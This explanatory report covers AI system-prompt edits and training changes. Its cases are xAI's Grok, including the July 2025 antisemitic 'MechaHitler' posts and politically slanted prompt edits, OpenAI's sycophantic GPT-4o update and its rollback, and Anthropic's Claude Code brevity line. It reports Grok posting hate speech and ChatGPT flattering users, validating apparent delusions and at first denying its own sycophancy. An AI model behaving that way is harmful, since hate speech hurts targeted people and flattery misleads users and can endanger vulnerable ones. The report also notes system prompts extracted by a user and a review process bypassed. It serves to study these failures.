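Alternatively, the doubt may have come from Grok's ordinary prompt. On the Thursday of the statement, Newsday found these lines in the version that xAI had just published: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." These lines don't distinguish between a weak newspaper story and the historical record of a genocide. By May 21, Grok was answering questions about both subjects from mainstream academic sources, so if the lines contributed, their effect was inconsistent.

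### July: published lines and retired ones

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On June 21 he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. On July 4 he said that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

Over that holiday weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," provided they were well substantiated. The second instruction was in place by Sunday, July 6, according to The Decoder's summary of the *New York Times* tests. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit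 CivAI, who dated the change to Monday.

Hansen considered the new wording more aggressive than the prompt of two months earlier, which had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Users were already reporting a difference in Grok's replies, one of which called electing more Democrats detrimental and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group.

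A second change went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7. xAI later described it as an update to a "code path" upstream of the bot, meaning software that runs before the model receives its input. The update caused the program that assembles the prompt to include deprecated instructions, which xAI had retired but not deleted. By this account, nobody wrote new instructions for the change.

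On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, some unprovoked. After an account using the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood, Grok claimed that people with such surnames often turned up in far-left activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler, and in another reply it recommended camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler."

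xAI's timeline is consistent with what outsiders saw. The company gave the update's duration as 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 PM Pacific, or 6 PM Eastern. Czopek records that at about 6 PM Eastern, Grok posted that the earlier messages had been an unacceptable error. xAI also acknowledged that it had seen the problem on the morning of July 8, so the bot probably kept running for at least three hours after someone at the company had noticed.

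That evening, xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" instruction from its published prompt, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts." Late on Friday, July 11 (already July 12 in much of the world), xAI apologized for the bot's "horrific behavior" and published a technical explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of it.

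To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing how the answers changed. It blamed three passages. The first was a statement that Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

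xAI identified two mechanisms. The wish to be engaging made Grok set aside its core values when an outrageous answer would entertain the user. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post made it carry on whatever earlier users in the thread had started, including hate speech. In a thread full of extremists, a bot that matches the tone of the conversation will write like an extremist.

xAI blamed different lines from the ones observers had suspected. On July 10, Willison (2025) had guessed that the cause was the two published instructions from the previous weekend. After xAI gave its explanation, he pointed out that the passage about offending people did not appear in its published prompt history. Outsiders therefore could not confirm whether the retired lines had existed, when xAI had last used them, or whether they were active on July 7 and 8.

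xAI's own actions leave some doubt about the published lines. Removing the "politically incorrect" instruction on the evening of July 8 suggests that someone there considered it a possible cause. The later explanation doesn't mention it. Both sets of instructions were probably in front of the model during those 16 hours, and both pushed in the same direction, so the published one may have made things worse even if it could not have caused the posts alone.

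### The return of the line

Within days, xAI again told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, this time if it could support them with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims." The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the new prompt, which xAI published with its apology. The instruction to assume bias now covered X users as well as the media. Another new line allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format on a subjective political question. These additions addressed the manipulation that Musk had complained about.

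Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to The Decoder's summary of the *New York Times* analysis, xAI returned on July 15 to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the mid-July edit removed that permission. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the permission was still in the published text at about the same time.

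Reports of the edits probably differed because xAI kept several prompts. The reply bot on X and the newer Grok 4, released on July 9, had separate files, and xAI edited more than one that week. Reporters who looked at different files, or at the same file a few hours apart, would have seen different text. This confusion arose even though the prompts were public, so anyone describing a prompt edit needs to specify the product, the file and the time.

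### What the published edits did to political answers

The *New York Times* measured the effect of these edits by asking Grok 41 political questions through its developer interface, using the system prompts that xAI had in place at different dates. The questions came from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. Running the old prompts recreated earlier versions of the bot, so the reporters did not need answers recorded at the time.

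With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016 because it lacked neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. With the July 8 version, it described the number of genders as potentially infinite, but with the July 11 version, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

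By July 11, the edits had pushed answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. This mixed result resembles those of the laboratory studies in which simple prompts only partly steered a model's ideology.

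The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the strongest public evidence that the slant came mainly from the prompt. But this method works only with prompts that outsiders have, so the reporters could not test the retired lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior on July 8. Their survey was also about policy, so it did not test whether the model would praise Hitler.

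Musk sometimes announced such changes himself. When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, he replied that he would "fix that by morning." The answer then changed to low fertility rates, a favorite concern of his, according to WBUR's (2025) summary of the same investigation. The summary does not specify how xAI made the change, although the speed suggests a prompt edit.

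### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

When xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. When asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts. Willison and others reproduced this, but not everyone got the same result. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* mentions a user for whom Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and chose the other side.

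The published system prompt contained an instruction to find sources representing all parties, but no instruction to consult Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports Willison's explanation that Grok had learned in training that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and inferred that his views were relevant when someone asked for its own. Grok's answers to differently worded questions support this. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a longer answer that compared several sources.

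xAI first added a developer's comment to the prompt, reported on July 13, to the effect that adopting its developers' public views was not the right policy for a truth-seeking AI. The comment promised "a fix to the underlying model." On July 15 xAI announced a further edit, telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

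A second patch dealt with a problem that stemmed from the July 8 incident. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the original posts, but a newer model could still find the posts online. In the new prompt, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked."

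Like OpenAI's line about goblins, these two patches countered a habit without removing it from the model. xAI acknowledged this for the searches about Musk when it promised to fix the model as well. The patches were also more transparent than the other changes in the series, because xAI explained the faults and published the changed text.

### Authorized, unauthorized and accidental changes

Whether xAI chose a change matters for the comparison with emergency powers, because an official acting without authority is a different problem from a government using its authority too freely. The classification below relies on xAI's own account for the February, May and July 7 cases.

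| Change | Time in effect | What outsiders could check | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Start unknown; gone by the morning of February 23 | The wording, and the return of the earlier behavior | Edit without authority, according to xAI |
| Instruction on "white genocide" | From about 3:15 AM Pacific on May 14, for some hours | The replies, but not the wording or the author | Edit without authority, according to xAI |
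| "Politically incorrect" and media-bias lines | The first from about July 6 to the evening of July 8, with a similar line back within days | The wording and dates | Open policy |
| Retired lines about tone and offense | 16 hours from about 11 PM Pacific on July 7 | The replies and the approximate end | Accidental reactivation, according to xAI |
| Grok 4 patches | From mid-July | The wording and the fault they addressed | Open policy, as a correction |

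"Open policy" here means only that xAI published the text and did not disown it. Hansen's comparison of the prompts shows that xAI had moved from discouraging deference to the media to presuming that the media is biased, but nobody outside the company knows who approved the wording. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

The accidental change is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Someone at xAI wrote the three lines, and the company presumably approved their earlier use. According to xAI, however, nobody approved their return on July 7. A review of new wording would not have caught the change because the lines were old.

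### Could a prompt have caused the July posts?

xAI's explanation put the fault outside the model. Its statement, which *Groks instructies* reprints, called the cause "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok." The software developer Ian Bicking had objected to this kind of explanation before xAI published its own. Willison quotes his argument, made about the published prompt edits, that no such tweak could drive other companies' models to racism, Nazism or fantasies of rape. Willison thought that even if the edit had unlocked the behavior, its ability to do so pointed to a much looser approach to safety at xAI than at other companies.

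The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came after the update and stopped when xAI took the bot offline. The ablations are stronger evidence, if xAI ran them properly, because they show which lines the behavior depended on. But the explanation includes no test posts or failure rates, so readers can't check the result. An ablation on Grok alone also doesn't address Bicking's comparison of Grok with other models, because it can't show whether the same lines would have had the same effect on Claude or ChatGPT.

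None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. "Match the tone of the post" could produce praise of Hitler only if the thread was hostile and the model's weights already made such praise fairly likely in hostile threads. Musk's remark that Grok was too compliant describes this weakness fairly well. The weakness comes from training as much as from instructions, since companies train models to refuse to go along with such threads.

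Earlier episodes also suggest that the model itself played some part. Under other prompts, Grok had recommended the death penalty for Musk and Trump in February and questioned the Holocaust death toll in May. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that Grok was trained partly on X posts, which contain a lot of misinformation and conspiracy theories. When Musk asked in June for politically incorrect training material, he received many false claims, including that secondhand smoke does not exist. But there is no evidence that the model running on July 8 had been trained on this material, and two and a half weeks would have been very quick for retraining.

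Bicking's premise about other models is probably too strong. In experiments by Neumann and colleagues, a sentence about the audience was enough to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe centrists with contempt. That is much less extreme than recommending camps, however, and the difference is a reasonable measure of what safety training had achieved at one company and not at the other.

Most plausibly, the instructions triggered the posts and weak safety training allowed them, in which case xAI and Bicking could both be partly right. xAI could have tested this directly at the time by running the July 8 threads, with and without the three lines, through that week's version of Grok 3 and several competing models. Outsiders had neither the full prompt nor a copy of that version.

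## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

In the last week of April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users extravagantly. Many people outside OpenAI blamed a line in its system prompt. They said the line told the model to match the user's "vibe", and that the flattery stopped when OpenAI removed it. OpenAI blamed the model instead. The reverse happened with Grok in July 2025, when xAI blamed the instructions while some outsiders suspected the model.

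The flattery came from a retrained version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, not from a system prompt edit. OpenAI edited the prompt as its first remedy, to limit the damage while it restored the earlier version.

The mistake came from an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who posted on X that the company had launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects but found an antidote." Willison (2025) quoted him and set the old and new prompts side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, posted on April 30. Willison added that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but that he had decided to believe it because the company had not denied it. A day later, Goldman (2025) reported the same comparison in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, though she thought the problem probably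 involved more than a few words in a prompt.

### How the training changed

The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

OpenAI begins post-training by fine-tuning a base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec, and whether users like the response. The model's final behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

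An update to ChatGPT's model often combines many small adjustments. Staff test each one independently, then merge them into one model and evaluate the result. The candidates for the April update included better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

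One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer, so the signal could also reward agreement. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

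It is less clear how new this use of feedback was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs data, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter explanation of April 29, describes such feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models to apply the Model Spec. The AI newsletter Interconnects assumed that user feedback normally entered training indirectly. These accounts would be consistent if OpenAI had long used the feedback in some form and made it a separate reward in April.

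An invented example shows how adding a reward signal can change which answer gets the higher reward. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Answer A points out that the plan has no obvious customers, and answer B calls the plan brilliant. Suppose the primary signal P scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, while the thumbs signal T scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.9. If w is T's share of the total weight, the reward is R = (1 − w)P + wT.

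| Weight on the thumbs signal (w) | Reward for the candid answer A | Reward for the flattering answer B | Answer that training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | B |

The primary signal gives each answer the same score in every row, but it counts for less as w rises, and once w passes one third the flattering answer wins. Adjustments can also pass when tested separately and fail when combined. If two teams each propose shifting 0.2 of the weight toward pleasing the user, the candid answer stays ahead with either change alone but loses with both. Reinforcement learning repeats such comparisons over a great many responses, so even a narrow advantage can have a large effect on the finished model.

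OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or an ablation showing how the model would have behaved without the thumbs signal. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the same diagnosis more confidently. It reports that teams reviewed the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

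### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality." Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that the company shared no benchmark results, since such improvements are hard to quantify.

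Over the weekend, users posted many examples on social media. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, reports that one person told ChatGPT they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT called a Reddit user's joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, genius and worth a $30,000 investment. In a more worrying case, the model praised the clarity and self-trust of someone who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

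BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) reports that when a journalist asked ChatGPT about its behavior, it at first denied being sycophantic. After searching the web and finding the complaints, it agreed that there was a real problem.

OpenAI monitored early usage for two days and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company edited the system prompt late that night. Around the same time, Altman posted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, and that some fixes would come that day and others during the week.

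On April 28, OpenAI began rolling ChatGPT back to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces Altman's April 29 post, in which he said that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day. OpenAI published its first explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

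The prompt edit reached users before the rollback started, but about two days after the rollout ended. Most of that delay was the time OpenAI took to recognize the problem.

### The old and new wording

The public knows the wording of the two prompts only because users extracted it. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted both versions, and Willison and Goldman relied on them.

The old prompt told GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." It also asked for natural conversation and genuine curiosity. OpenAI replaced this passage with instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly with the user," be direct, and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." The new prompt also told the model to remain professional and honest in a way that represented OpenAI and its values.

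The old passage is about manner and does not ask for praise or agreement, though people understandably blamed it, since a model that mirrors an excited user will sound excited. Willison later added a note to his post saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase was not the cause. The note also mentions observers who said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. Their observation is more useful evidence because it does not depend on OpenAI's word. If the phrase predates the update and the extreme flattery does not, the phrase cannot have caused the flattery alone.

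The instruction to match the user may still have contributed, since it could do more harm in a model that training had just made more sycophantic. McLaughlin's post would then be partly right. Nobody has published a test of the April 25 model with and without the instruction. xAI's July ablations on Grok pointed to a very similar instruction, but the two companies' conclusions don't conflict, since they concern different models.

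OpenAI said the new wording would "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" but gave no figures. Later experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues make a substantial but partial effect plausible. By asking for warmth and honesty in the same sentence, OpenAI may have hoped to avoid the kind of coldness that accuracy prompts caused in those experiments.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, answered questions on Reddit hours after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she said that system prompts can shape tone and adherence to policy but are too blunt to produce something as nuanced as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI relied more on training for honesty and tactful disagreement.

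The improvement users noticed that week may have come from both the rollback and a new system prompt. According to Goldman, Pliny compared the old prompt with the one in use after the rollback, so OpenAI had apparently kept the new wording when it restored the older model. If so, users who found ChatGPT more sensible on April 30 were using the older model with the newer prompt.

### Why testing did not catch it

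OpenAI reviewed updates in several ways before launch. In offline evaluations, it tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company called vibe checks. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, in A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

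None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the lack of a sycophancy evaluation astonished some AI experts, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. They relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks, so a good result mainly confirmed that the training had worked. Side-by-side comparisons have another weakness. In a post that Nolan quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that a more flattering answer wins a single comparison but that users hate flattery when they get it everywhere.

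The winning candidate was called HH internally. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users in the A/B tests preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. How often users returned had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update.

OpenAI said that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them the team had found that HH seemed off, was too eager to keep a conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

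Both accounts could be literally true if the channel was separate from the formal testing. Each also has a weakness. OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the rollback and had an interest in saying it had received only a vague warning. Many of the newspaper's sources were anonymous and spoke months later, when the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits. But a remark by Altman supports the view that the problem was no secret. When the update came out, he conceded that GPT-4o still "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and promised a fix, The Decoder reported.

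The accounts agree that OpenAI had good metrics but also a warning from people whose job was to judge the model's manner, and that it launched because the users who had tried the model liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let such judgments block future launches. Willison's post of May 2 describes the decision to favor the metrics over the vibe checks as the biggest mistake.

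Users then noticed the sycophancy that the tests had missed within a weekend, partly because the flattery was so clumsy. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, argued in a quote published by VentureBeat that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was very bad at being a sycophant, and that a more skillful model would be harder to detect. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, similarly told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic may only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice.

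OpenAI acted faster on a fault that it did measure. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI gave this reason in one sentence of its *Model Release Notes*, the help page where it lists changes to its models.

### The Model Spec before and after

ChatGPT's new behavior already violated OpenAI's published rules. The April 11 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated two weeks before the update, has a section titled "Don't be sycophantic", which says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time." Under this section, the facts the model gives should not change with how a user phrases a question. When users ask for a critique of their work, the model should be a firm sounding board and give constructive feedback.

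One example in the section is a haiku about fast food in a hotel room that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A good answer praises its specific details, suggests a sensory image and mentions the syllables. An answer that only praises it counts as a violation. By that standard, the reply to the person who felt like a god was clearly a violation. The concern predated April. The Decoder had already reported, in the headline of *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, its article on the expanded Model Spec of February, that the company wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

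The rule against sycophancy has user-level authority, so a user who wants only praise can ask for it. Most of the people who posted screenshots that weekend had not. The old system prompt did not override the rule either, because an instruction to match a user's tone does not tell the model to agree with the user. The flattery therefore departed from the specification, as OpenAI acknowledged when it said the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

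OpenAI did not revise the Model Spec in response. The next update listed in the release notes, dated September 12, 2025, mainly dealt with authority levels and models that act on a user's behalf. The April text therefore stayed in force while OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behavior three times in five days. The new weights moved the behavior away from the specification, and the prompt edit and the rollback moved it back. The prompt edit did this by briefly restating what the specification already required.

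The Model Spec helped outsiders judge the episode. Nolan quoted the relevant section on April 29, and Adler told Goldman that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model with clearly different goals from the ones it wanted. But the document did not prevent the fault. Agreement with the Model Spec was only one of the considerations behind the reward signals, and no launch test checked whether the model followed that section. OpenAI conceded that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations.

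The rollback also did not fully return the model to the specification. OpenAI restored the version it had released in late March, known internally as GG. Altman's complaint about "the last couple" of updates covered GG too, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as sycophantic. They write that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people went on using GG, which was less sycophantic than the April update and provoked much less protest.

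The default model became noticeably less validating only in August 2025, with GPT-5. The *Times* investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The investigation describes ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some users through that spring and summer, well beyond the few days the April update was live. The cases are individual reports, so they cannot show how much any one version contributed.

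### Too subtle to announce

OpenAI admitted on May 2 that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle", and that its release notes had contained too little information. Altman had posted about the update, and the April 25 release notes mentioned better problem-solving, changes to when the model saved memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The company said these changes made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. Neither the post nor the notes mentioned that OpenAI had added a reward for users' approval.

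OpenAI had already explained why its notes gave so little detail. The Decoder reported during the rollout that the company had said it lacked research methods for tracking and describing small changes in behavior, and had called making a model update an "artisanal, multi-person effort". Its note on an August 2024 update joked about "bug fixes and performance improvements" before admitting the same difficulty. Nobody can determine the effects of retraining by inspecting a model's weights, but OpenAI knew in April that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it could have told users so without knowing what the signal would do.

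The excuse applies even less to a prompt edit, because the company has the exact words it changed. Yet OpenAI gave Sunday night's edit less formal notice than the update it was meant to correct. The April 29 release notes record that OpenAI reverted GPT-4o but do not mention the system prompt. Users learned of the edit from McLaughlin's post on X, which did not quote it, and later from OpenAI's May 2 explanation. OpenAI has since listed some prompt edits in its release notes, including a January 2026 edit to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant.

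OpenAI had also judged the update to be subtle based on the evaluations that missed the problem. A company that announces only the changes it expects people to notice will say least about those whose effects it has misjudged. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, along with their known limitations, whether or not it considered them subtle.

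## How companies review and test prompt edits

The checks OpenAI designed for new models missed ChatGPT's flattery. A company can release a system prompt edit with far fewer checks, or none. In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone. A more careful company has a second person approve the edit, tests the model with the new prompt, releases it to a few users first, monitors the results and keeps a way to undo the edit.

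The best-documented edit that went through several of these checks and still did damage was made to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited how much the agent wrote. It removed the line four days later because a test had shown that the line made the model worse at its work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, explains what the company had done before the change and how it found the fault.

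### Who may propose an edit, and who approves it

Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, transcribes a July interview in which Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar described their review procedure. The system prompt has a code owner, a person who must approve every change to it. Far more people can propose changes, and so can software. Claude Tag, an assistant that works in the company's Slack channels, was by then producing 65 percent of the code changes that the product engineering team accepted. Wu said that automated review alone now handles many changes to the outer parts of Claude Code, but that a code owner still reads the most critical changes.

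Requiring a second person's approval catches lines that a colleague would recognize as wrong. Most reviewers would have questioned an instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. The check fails if someone can bypass it, as happened at xAI in May 2025. It also fails if the harmful text isn't in the change that the reviewer reads, as with the retired lines that a code update put back into Grok's prompt in July 2025. Catching that requires comparing the full prompt that the model receives before and after the change.

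Anthropic's line would have looked harmless to almost any reviewer. It told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, which are requests to run a command or open a file, and to keep final replies to "≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." A coding agent may make dozens of tool calls in one task. The line had no bug in the usual sense, because it correctly stated what Anthropic wanted. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer, using Opus 4.7, on faulty ordinary code from the same period, the tool found the mistake. Reading the prompt line more closely would not have helped in the same way, because a prompt line's effect appears only when the model runs.

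### What weeks of testing missed

Anthropic wrote the line because Opus 4.7, its upcoming model, was much wordier than its predecessor and so used more output tokens. It also tried to reduce the wordiness through training and through changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, and shipped it with the new model.

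There was some reason to expect the limit to do harm, since Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. A model reads its own earlier text as it writes, so the sentences between tool calls can help it work out what to do next. This could explain the harm, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it does.

After users complained about Claude Code's quality, Anthropic ran more line-by-line ablations of the system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. On one of them, a single line lowered scores by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The earlier tests hadn't included that evaluation, so they didn't detect the drop. Anthropic hasn't named the evaluation, said how many tasks it contains, or given results for the others.

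The company also says the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not list. The 3 percent figure therefore measures the line's effect within one prompt, and the effect might be larger or smaller in another.

### How many tasks it takes to see a small drop

A 3 percent drop is hard to detect even with the right evaluation. For example, a model might solve 70 percent of the tasks in a coding test under the old prompt and 67 percent under the new one. These figures are invented because Anthropic gives no baseline. It also doesn't say whether its 3 percent means three percentage points or 3 percent of the earlier score.

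Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that is real, which they call 80 percent power. If the company draws a separate random set of tasks for each prompt, the number it needs per prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a normal curve that correspond to the two standards. With 0.70 and 0.67 this gives 7.84 × 0.431 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 tasks for each version of the prompt.

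The company needs far fewer tasks if it runs the same ones under both prompts. Most of the noise in the first design comes from one set of tasks being harder than the other by chance. With identical tasks, only those whose outcome changes carry any information. If 10 percent change, with 6.5 percent going from solved to failed and 3.5 percent going the other way, the net loss is still three points, and the company needs about 870 tasks (7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0009).

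| Drop from a 70 percent baseline | Separate tasks for each prompt | Same tasks under both, 10 percent change outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points (to 67 percent) | about 3,750 each | about 870 |
| 2.1 points (3 percent of 70) | about 7,600 each | about 1,780 |
| 1 point (to 69 percent) | about 33,200 each | about 7,840 |

A test of 200 tasks, run under both prompts, would detect the three-point drop only about one time in four, so a result of "no regressions" would be weak evidence that no such drop had occurred. The April line reached three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7), so testing that one edit on 870 tasks per model, under both prompts, would take 5,220 runs.

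Running more evaluations makes false alarms more likely. If a line had no effect and the company checked it on 20 independent evaluations, each with a 2.5 percent chance of showing a false drop, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one did. Anthropic found a drop on one evaluation out of a broader set, so it could be due to chance, though that is less likely because two models showed it.

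Speed is much easier to protect than answer quality, because engineers can track speed with repeatable measures and nobody has an equivalent for whether an answer is good. In August 2026, Anthropic's engineers made Claude's website and desktop app about three times faster in two weeks, with more than 3,000 changes. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), the team said that none of them caused an incident for customers. Claude, which wrote the fixes, replaced noisy timings with measures that come out the same on every run, such as the number of processor instructions. On one heavily used piece of code, an automatic check then rejected any change that raised that number.

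### Trying an edit on staff first

In a gradual rollout, a company turns on a change for a small group of users and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. Companies usually do this with a feature flag, a software switch that can be on for some users and off for others. During the speed work, Anthropic's engineers added nearly 200 temporary flags for risky changes and released the riskiest changes to employees first. Gradual rollouts can catch faults that appear only in real use, and they limit how many people a fault affects.

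Employees are good testers only if they use the same version the public will use. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to human error in packaging a release. Two personal blogs then described the code. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) reports that employees were already working under the limits of 25 and 100 words, while the public version asked for brevity without numbers. The employees' version also differed in other ways, such as asking Claude to act more like a collaborator.

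This fits Anthropic's statement that it tested the line for weeks, and it suggests a reason the testing failed. If the line did harm only in combination with other parts of the prompt, employees whose prompt had different parts may not have experienced it. This explanation is unproven. The leaked code was about two weeks older than the edit, and Anthropic may have changed both versions in the meantime.

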